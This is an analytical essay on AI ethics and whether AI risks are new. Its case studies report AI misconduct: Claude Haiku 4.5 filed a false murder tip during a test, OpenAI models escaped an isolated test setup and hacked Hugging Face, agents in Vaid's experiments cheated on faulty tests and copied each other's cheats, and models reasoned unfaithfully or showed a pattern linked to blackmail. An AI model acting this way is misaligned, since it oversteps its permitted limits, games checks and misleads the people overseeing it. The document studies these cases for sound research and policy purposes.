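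### From new risks to separate ethics

The usual case for AI ethics as a separate subject goes from new risks to missing rules and then to separate work. Each step needs a premise:

1. AI creates some risks that earlier technologies did not.
2. No existing rule covers a new risk.
3. If no rule covers a risk, people have to do ethical work to decide what the rule should be.
4. Established fields, such as medical or business ethics, can't do this work.
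5. So there has to be separate ethical work on AI.

Whether a risk from AI counts as new depends on how it is described. False statements have ruined reputations since ancient times, but only recently could a chatbot ruin someone's reputation with a false statement that no person wrote or read beforehand. Any risk can be made to look old or new by changing the amount of detail in its description, so the best approach is to use the level of detail at which the relevant rules operate. In defamation law, the chatbot's appearance is irrelevant, but the absence of a human writer matters because liability often depends on what the publisher knew.

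Existing rules already cover some new risks. The general duty to take reasonable care, for example, applies to driverless cars, although judges developed it before such cars existed. Maner himself notes that ethical problems may arise mainly where policies clash, in which case writing more policies won't help.

An ethical question can be easy to answer even when no rule covers it. Maner mentions office workers who developed painful injuries from badly designed keyboards. Employers clearly shouldn't require staff to use equipment that is likely to injure them. Fixing the problem took little moral philosophy and mostly required medical evidence, better keyboards and some bargaining over who would pay.

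The hardest claim to defend is that established fields can't deal with the risks of AI. Hospitals already have ethics committees, and banks have compliance departments. In a debate in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, 2026), Paula Boddington argues that older fields of practical ethics have useful resources for AI. Thomas Grote doubts that AI ethics can take its methods from bioethics, because he thinks the problems have a different structure. But that would be a reason to use different methods, which doctors and bankers could also learn.

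A more modest argument, which avoids most of these objections, is that some gaps recur in many fields and so justify shared work. For example, a hospital, a bank and a court may all need to know who is responsible when an unsupervised AI agent makes a mistake. If each profession works this out alone, they will repeat each other's efforts and may reach conflicting answers. This argument doesn't justify treating every use of AI as a new moral problem.

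### Robodebt: grave harm from simple automation

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government tried to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients through an automated scheme known as Robodebt. According to a summary of the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The student's income for the year is 13 × $1,300 = $16,900, which averages $650 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The scheme would treat the student, who in fact earned nothing while on benefits, as having earned $650 in each of those fortnights, and might demand money back.

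The commission found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, or about $4,000 each.

The government had hoped to use AI to analyse the data. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that Data61, a national data science body, warned that the data might not be good enough, and that the scheme ended up using fixed rules instead. Robodebt wasn't new in kind, because clerks could have divided a year's income by 26 by hand and sent out the same demands, which would have wronged people in the same way.

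The risk from Robodebt was new in degree. Officials had averaged incomes "relatively seldom" before Robodebt, and usually by agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Automation let them average the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people without anyone looking closely at each case. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission called this removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

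The law already set out how to calculate income, so Robodebt did not arise from a policy vacuum. Officials mainly needed to obey the existing law. AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) argues that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. An ethicist looking only for new risks would have had little reason to examine the scheme, which had cost the government more than $2.4 billion by June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

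### Credit scoring: a bias older than AI

Lenders discriminated long before they had AI. In the 1930s an American federal agency drew maps that marked many Black neighbourhoods as hazardous places to lend. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Grotto gives credit scoring as an example of an area where bias was a risk well before AI. On a paper scorecard, a loan officer adds up points for an applicant's job, savings and address. If the points for address favour white neighbourhoods, the scorecard discriminates in much the same way as a biased AI model.

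The rules are old too. Since the 1970s American law has banned lenders from discriminating by race or sex and entitled refused applicants to the reasons. According to Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven in *Ethics of AI*, the more complex AI models assess credit risk better than simple statistical ones, but their developers often can't explain an individual result. A useful tool therefore conflicts with an existing rule. Under Grotto and colleagues' presumption, which is a sensible starting point, a lender that can't give an applicant genuine reasons shouldn't let the model refuse them.

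Buijsman and colleagues also note that checking a model for bias can require data on race or gender, which raises a privacy problem, but an auditor of paper scorecards would need the same data. A better candidate for a new problem is the case, described earlier, of borrowers who pay more under a model because they fill in forms at three in the morning on old phones. No loan officer would have spotted that pattern, and discrimination law doesn't cover it. There is a real gap in the rules on which correlations a lender may use, but it is much narrower than "bias in AI".

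### Codebreaking by AI

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps payments and messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods.

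The flaws are therefore only newly noticed, but somebody is more likely to exploit them than before because AI can now help to find them.

The nearest analogy is human codebreaking. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, which IBM kept secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, the US government's codebreakers. Two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method more than a decade later. Our intuitions about that case apply easily here. Whoever finds a weakness should give defenders time to act and assume that someone else will find it too.

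Strictly, this analogy fails Maner's test, which requires an analogy with another machine. That requirement made sense for a hospital's day counter but makes little sense for AI, which people build to do human work. If we drop the requirement, AI codebreaking is an old problem that AI has made worse, which is also how Floridi classifies it. It is worse because skilled codebreakers are rare and take years to train, whereas a company can run many copies of a model and sell access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop such attacks.

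Before the weaknesses were discovered, NIST had already issued "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics, so the weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the announcement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. Preparations for one danger also protected against another, which is a point in favour of extending existing safeguards before inventing new ones.

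It is less clear who should decide what the public learns. Academic cryptographers normally publish their attacks so that others can check them and repair the damage. Here two companies consulted one government about what to disclose and when, although people in every country depend on the same cryptography. IBM's secret raised the same question fifty years ago. If AI models keep finding such weaknesses, companies and governments will face this question much more often and will need an agreed answer.

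## Features of AI that may create new risks

NIST calls the risks of AI "in many ways unique". An appendix to its AI framework lists 14 risks that are "new or increased" compared with those of ordinary software, but doesn't separate the new ones from the increased ones. The 14 risks fall roughly into four groups.

| Source of risk | What NIST lists |
| --- | --- |
| Data | The data may misrepresent the setting in which people use the system, and nobody may know the right answers; systems depend on large and complex data; data go out of date or lose their context; combining data threatens privacy |
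| The model | Changes during training can transform performance; a system may contain trillions of decision points; reusing pre-trained models adds uncertainty; large models fail in ways that are hard to predict; their workings are opaque |
| Testing and upkeep | Testing standards are immature; it is hard to decide what to test; systems need more frequent maintenance; developers can detect side effects only statistically |
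| Environment | Developing AI takes a great deal of computing, which affects the planet |

Some features of AI can make its errors hard to detect or prevent. The data needed to check a model may be missing. A bank never finds out whether the loan applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can check its model only on the people it accepted. Models also need maintenance because the conditions they work in change. A junk mail filter gets worse as senders change their wording, even if nobody touches the filter. Companies also adapt general models that others have built, known as pre-trained models. A firm that builds a legal assistant on one may inherit faults that it has no means of finding.

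NIST also names security attacks that older guidance does not fully address. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input to make the model err, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

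Most of the items on NIST's list are older risks that AI increases. Company databases went out of date long before machine learning, and NIST elsewhere counts energy use among the risks AI shares with other software. Opacity and unpredictable failure are more likely to be new. The list dates from 2023, before AI agents were common, and mostly treats AI systems one at a time. It does not cover who is responsible for an agent's actions, what happens when many organisations rely on one model, or how agents influence each other.

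### Learned behaviour and opacity

When a machine learning system fails, there may be no human-written rule that explains the failure. In Robodebt, a person had written the rule that failed, and anyone who read it could see the mistake.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Rich Caruana and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent asthmatic patients home would have denied them the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

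Nobody wrote that rule. The model learned it from a real pattern in the data, so the training procedure worked as intended. The researchers noticed the rule only because they could read this model. They had also trained a more accurate neural network, but decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody would notice.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, using numbers adjusted during training. Its developer can look up every number, but no single number represents a concept such as asthma, and each one affects many different outputs, so the outputs can be hard to explain. Commercial secrecy is a separate problem, which a court can end by ordering a company to hand over its model. Even with all the numbers, the court's experts might be unable to explain why the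 model refused someone a loan.

Interpretability research tries to find out which calculations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular questions. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern associated with Texas became active inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

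The same researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. But when they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, a method people learn at school but not the one the model had used.

The reasoning that many newer models write before they answer can mislead in a similar way. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%.

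Another method is to train a probe, a simple detector for one pattern inside a model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) trained one to detect whether a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, was processing a statement that cheating on a test was allowed. A score of 0 matched a model working alone, and a score of 1 matched a model that had been told it could cheat. The average score was 0.49 after the model saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. This suggests that the label worked partly as permission, but the margins of error overlap. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers also identified a pattern, which they called "desperation", in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose under pressure and made cheating and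 blackmail more likely in tests.

Such findings can be useful even if incomplete. For example, Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in models' hiring decisions by neutralising the patterns for race and gender, without having to explain everything else the models did.

Interpretability methods are much less useful to a person who wants to know why a model refused them a loan. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight into how their model responded for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for, so a clean result doesn't show that a model contains nothing dangerous. Outsiders also can't use these methods on most commercial models, because the companies don't release the weights.

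Medicines are the closest precedent for this kind of opacity. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could rely on it because experience and trials had shown its effects on patients. Opacity is therefore new in kind for software, but not for technology in general. The comparison also suggests testing models by their results when nobody can explain them. But aspirin has a handful of uses, while one language model has thousands, and a good result in one use is weak evidence about another.

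### Autonomy and responsibility

Unlike an ordinary program, an AI agent chooses its own steps, so it may do something that nobody approved or even considered. The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there would then be nobody to hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and were free to act on them.
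2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator answers for how they use it, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't work as described.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so the manufacturer doesn't fix the rules it follows.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control everything it does.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

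Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap. He assumed that it makes no sense to hold the machine itself responsible.

The third premise applies only loosely to today's agents, because most run on models that stop learning before the public uses them. But even a fixed model can end up in a situation that nobody tested, so the fourth premise may still be true.

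The first premise is too strict. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but we still hold them responsible because they chose to drive while exhausted. Similarly, a developer can be responsible for releasing an agent without reasonable precautions, even if they had no control over what it did next.

A developer may be liable for harm caused by an AI agent even if they could not have predicted exactly what the agent would do. In the Scottish case of *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still held the workmen's employer liable for his burns, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp. If courts treat agents similarly, developers will be liable for foreseeable kinds of harm, even when an agent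 causes them in an unexpected way.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In a test Anthropic was running on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the witness form, indicating that it might have information about a real case.

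The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old tests, stopped the testing process the same day, and told the police on 7 October. By then, the tip had been in police records for 81 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

According to Novaknown, the model's instructions barred it from opening or signing in to accounts, buying things, giving personal details or submitting "anything destructive", but did not clearly prohibit submitting an ordinary form. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content. That may well be true, but it would have made no difference to a detective who read the content.

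In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that Matthias treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, each with some bearing on the false tip.

| Gap | What is missing | In Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Somebody whom it is fair to blame | Nobody at Anthropic decided to send a false tip |
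| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain their conduct to the people it affects | Anthropic can describe what the model did, but no person had a reason for doing it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | The police couldn't have explained the tip to the victim's family, because they didn't know about it |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Nobody made sure that the test kept away from sensitive forms |

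The culpability gap exists in criminal law. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to have information about an offence, but only if the person knows they have none. When Claude sent a tip, no employee knew about it, so the law doesn't seem to apply to anyone.

The other gaps are easier to close. Anthropic chose to run the test on live websites, wrote the instructions and took more than two months to find the tip, and people can answer for each of these. Deborah Johnson argues more generally in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology doesn't make such gaps inevitable, and that whether one appears depends on how people choose to design machines and assign duties.

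Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly agree, but think holding developers liable is not enough. They want systems to remain under "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. A system must respond to the reasons that matter to people, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The Philadelphia test failed the first condition, since anyone at Anthropic would have seen a good reason to leave a murder inquiry alone. Paying a fine does not meet these conditions, though it might encourage a company to meet them next time.

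The police criticised technology companies, saying they must do everything necessary to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic accepted that Claude should not have submitted the form, said that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", and announced that it had notified the agencies involved. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures by directing AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

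The impact was minimal partly by luck. If the form had reached a detective, an invented sighting might have wasted days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second case did much more damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one in a supposedly isolated environment. City & State PA (2026) reports that the models got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

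California sued OpenAI on 16 November on two legal grounds, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that the company's practices are a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, missed obvious signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and then obstructed the state's investigation.

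California's case is nearly the opposite of Matthias's argument that nobody could foresee what a learning machine would do. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. The state doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted or expected a break-in at Hugging Face in particular.

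OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This could help either side. If the whole industry knew about the problem, OpenAI can hardly say the risk was a surprise. But it may also mean that nobody yet had a reliable way to contain such models, and the court would then have to decide whether OpenAI should have run the test at all.

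California wants the court to stop the unlawful practices, return the money people lost to them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

Automated share trading is the nearest earlier technology to modern AI agents. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $400 million. Nobody had chosen those trades, but Knight bore the losses, and regulators later fined it for inadequate controls. Nobody thought a new theory of responsibility was necessary. Modern agents can do a much wider range of things that nobody planned, so it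 is harder to list precautions in advance. This is a difference of degree, and the case for holding the developer to account is much the same.

### Scale and sameness

When many firms use the same model for hiring, an odd prejudice in the model affects applicants to all of them, whereas a hiring manager with that prejudice affects applicants to only one firm. Researchers call this dependence on the same or similar models algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one variety of a crop and can all lose their harvest to a single disease.

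Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is one in ten.

| | Ten independent employers | Ten employers with one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
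| Average number of wrongful rejections per person | 1 | 1 |
| People with no wrongful rejections | 35% | 90% |
| People whom all ten wrongly reject | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

The number of mistakes is the same in both cases. With one model, they affect fewer people, and most people never suffer any, but the harm to those affected is much worse. Someone rejected by one employer can look for another job, but may have no way to earn a living if every employer rejects them.

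Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that the practice is wrong because of this concentration. On their view, an employer that rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not necessarily wrong them, but it is much more serious if the same arbitrary reason shuts that person out of a large part of the job market.

The figure of one in ten billion exaggerates the contrast, because human recruiters don't make independent mistakes either. Suppose a tenth of qualified applicants have a foreign accent, and each recruiter wrongly rejects 55% of them but only 5% of the others. The average error rate is still 10%, but all ten recruiters now reject about one qualified applicant in 4,000. With a single model, the number would still be about 400 times higher.

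Monoculture can also harm employers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), analyse two firms that hire from the same pool. Each firm may do better by using an algorithm that is more accurate than its own recruiters, whatever the other firm does, yet the two can end up with worse employees on average if both use it. If the firms judge candidates separately, the second can find a good candidate whom the first missed, but they lose this advantage when they share a ranking.

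*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, models employers that share a hiring algorithm. In the model, these employers tend to hire less suitable people, but more applicants get their first choice of job, and those who can send out many applications gain less of an advantage over those who can't.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They consistently found some cases that every available system got wrong. Improving one system rarely reduced the number of these cases.

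*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, covers more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different companies. An employer that seeks a second opinion from another company's model may therefore get much the same answer.

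These studies measure errors on test questions and classification tasks, so they don't show how many job applicants are rejected everywhere they apply. The hiring audits described earlier found that models can even be biased in opposite directions. Employers that use the same model may also give it different instructions, which would make their decisions less alike.

Credit scoring created a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system, before AI did. Many American lenders have used the same company's credit scores since around 1990, and an error in someone's file can lead one lender after another to refuse them. AI extends this problem from loans to almost any decision that involves reading a document. Choosing partly by lot could be a fairly simple remedy. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning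 Should Be Randomized* (2024) that decision-makers should sometimes do this. For example, an employer could interview a few borderline candidates at random. The employer would lose little if the model can barely distinguish between those candidates, and people whom the model underrates would have a chance somewhere.

### Interaction among agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's output. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test was faulty and required a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass it. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

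Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Further experiments changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
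| --- | --- | --- |
| One accepted cheat in the record (gpt-5.6-luna) | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat in the record (gpt-4.1) | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat in the record (gpt-5.6-terra) | 17% | 58% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest agent, where the cheat had no label | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |

The 44% in the first row is surprisingly high for agents who had not seen anyone cheat. Vaid traced a similar result to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and did not read the sentence. Some agents may therefore have cheated because they received mixed messages, since the rule forbade getting around the tests while the sentence implied that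 passing them was what counted.

In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat can spread because it looks permitted and because it shows other agents a method that works. A rejection makes clear that the cheat is not permitted, but agents can still see the method. Deleting rejected work from the record might help more, though Vaid did not test this.

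The timing of the warning also mattered. When an honest agent warned its teammates about a cheat that had no label, 20% of them cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record showed the cheat as accepted.

Cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

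Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid didn't choose which other agents would cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the cheating did not persist.

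The experiments have clear limits. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be a mistake to rank companies on this result.

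Similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents working on mathematical proofs. Their shared library automatically stored every proof the checker accepted, including fraudulent ones, and other agents found these when looking for good techniques. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents found a message board, and bad behaviour seems to have spread among them. At least one agent used exploits that others had suggested.

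It is difficult to know how much the message board contributed to the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have led agents to misbehave, or it may mostly have brought together agents that were already misbehaving. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees. They make it more plausible that influence also played some part at Hugging Face, but they can't show how large that part was.

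Programs have interacted badly before. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the main American share index down by about 9% before it recovered most of the loss within minutes. Computer worms have spread from machine to machine since the 1980s. But trading programs react to prices according to rules set by their programmers, and worms spread by copying their own code. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, including those that had been shown a cheat that worked. The idea of cheating seems to have spread, rather than a piece of code. This differs in kind from how the earlier programs interacted, and is closer to how cheating spreads among people.

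Developers can't judge how agents will behave together by testing them one at a time. Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during safety tests, and accepting code only after it has passed tests hidden from the agents. Human institutions use similar precautions, such as unannounced audits, but an audit after a month may come too late for a team of agents that can finish several rounds of work in an afternoon.

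## Whether preventing harm is enough

Preventing harm and mitigating new risks are both ways of avoiding something bad. Vincent Müller argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people should not frame AI ethics entirely in terms of risk, and gives five reasons. Because he is criticizing a focus on risk rather than harm, not all five apply to framing AI ethics in terms of preventing harm.

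### Müller's five objections

Some ethical considerations are not about consequences, and this counts against harm prevention too. Someone who cares only about preventing harm has no reason to object to the employer described earlier, which secretly read its staff's messages without leaving them worse off. The best reply is that an aim doesn't have to be the only standard of conduct. A hospital aims to make patients better, but it still needs their consent. Preventing harm could likewise be the aim of AI ethics while people's rights limit how anyone pursues it, though AI ethics would then involve more than preventing harm.

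Müller also points out that people disagree about how to evaluate consequences. For example, someone who wants to prevent harm has to decide whether ruining ten families is worse than leaving 1,000 families short of money for a while. This shows that preventing harm takes ethical thought, but it doesn't show that the aim is wrong. Medicine's aim isn't wrong just because doctors disagree about whether a longer life is better than a more comfortable one.

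In Müller's view, technical work on reducing risk is not part of ethics. On this view, an engineer who adds a backup battery to a surgical robot is doing engineering, not ethics. This distinction matters for deciding what philosophers should study, but it hardly counts against harm prevention as a practical aim, because the battery protects the patient whatever we call the work. Some technical work also involves an ethical choice. An engineer who sets a cancer detector's alarm threshold is deciding how many unnecessary biopsies to accept for each tumour found.

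Müller observes that some bad consequences are actual, and not just risks. This is a reason to talk about harm instead of risk, but it raises a problem for the word "prevention". The Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud needed their money back, but returning it could not prevent the harm they had already suffered. The simplest answer is to aim to repair harm as well as prevent it.

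Finally, Müller wants AI ethics to offer a vision of a future worth wanting. This is the most serious objection to the view that preventing harm is enough. A chatbot that refused every request would do almost no harm through its answers, but nobody would have a reason to build it. One could reply that people want different futures and that ethicists have no special authority to choose between them. On this view, AI ethics should work like traffic rules, which prevent collisions but let drivers choose where to go. The reply is convincing for private choices, such as whether to use an AI tutor at home, but less so for choices that people have to make together, such as what schools should teach once AI can do most homework.

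### Benefit, and the cost of not using AI

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) sets out a positive vision for Europe. It describes four opportunities that AI offers, each with a matching risk.

| Opportunity | How AI might help | Matching risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-realisation | It takes over dull work, as the washing machine did, and frees time for other things | Old skills lose their value too fast, and some people bear most of the cost |
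| Human agency | People can do more, better and faster | People treat AI as beyond understanding, and nobody takes responsibility for it |
| What societies can achieve | It helps to cure diseases and organise transport | People hand over decisions they should keep, and can no longer spot or correct mistakes |
| Social cohesion | It helps people coordinate on problems such as climate change | Constant nudging wears away people's ability to decide for themselves |

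They add that a society can lose out by using AI too little because of fear, clumsy regulation, lack of investment or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

Floridi and colleagues also compared six earlier sets of AI principles, 47 in all, and found that they largely matched the four used in bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

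Doing good is different from not doing harm. A company that invents a life-saving tool and never releases it does no harm with it, but it does no good either. The two principles still overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* explains that helping others often means preventing or removing harm. A tool that finds cancers early, for example, does good by preventing harm from disease. The usual aim of AI ethics is to prevent harm done by AI systems, which doesn't include harm from disease.

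Suppose a country scans a million people a year for a certain cancer, and 2,000 of them die because doctors miss a treatable tumour. An AI tool would save 600 of these people, but its mistakes would kill 100 others whose tumours the doctors would have spotted without it, so overall it would save 500 lives a year. The regulator could insist on two more years of testing, which would reduce the deaths from the tool's mistakes to 20 a year.

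Waiting two years leads to 1,000 more deaths (2 × 500). After that, the improved tool saves 580 people a year instead of 500, so it takes another 12.5 years (1,000 ÷ 80) to make up the loss. A newer tool will probably have replaced it by then. But a regulator who counted only the deaths that AI causes would choose to wait, because waiting prevents 200 such deaths in the first two years and 80 a year afterwards.

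The example assumes that the regulator already knows what the tool will do. Suppose instead there is a four-in-five chance that the tool saves 500 lives a year overall, and a one-in-five chance that it has a hidden fault and causes 3,000 extra deaths a year. Releasing it would then be expected to cause 200 extra deaths a year (0.2 × 3,000 − 0.8 × 500), so testing it first makes sense. The regulator could also try the tool in a few hospitals, which would save some lives during the wait if it works and limit the harm if it is faulty.

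### Justice and power

Totals of lives saved and lost do not show who benefits from AI or who makes the decisions. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff wants ethicists to ask who gains power from a technology, whom it exploits, who has a say in it and what business model is behind it. According to Mühlhoff, researchers who look for bias in AI are fixing bugs for the industry for free unless they also confront the profits and inequalities that produce the bias. He thinks the real alignment problem is making companies serve the public, and that this requires regulation.

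Suppose a warehouse company uses AI to set its workers' shifts. The system makes no mistakes, treats every group alike and gives most people the hours they want. But nobody can challenge a schedule, and the manager could use the system to punish anyone who joins a union. Auditors looking for harm would find none. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) helps explain what is wrong. Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it.

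The arrangement is bad partly because it puts the workers at risk of harm, as someone who puts harm first can answer. But if that risk were the whole problem, a reliably kind manager would solve it, whereas Pettit would still want the workers to have a way to challenge the schedule.

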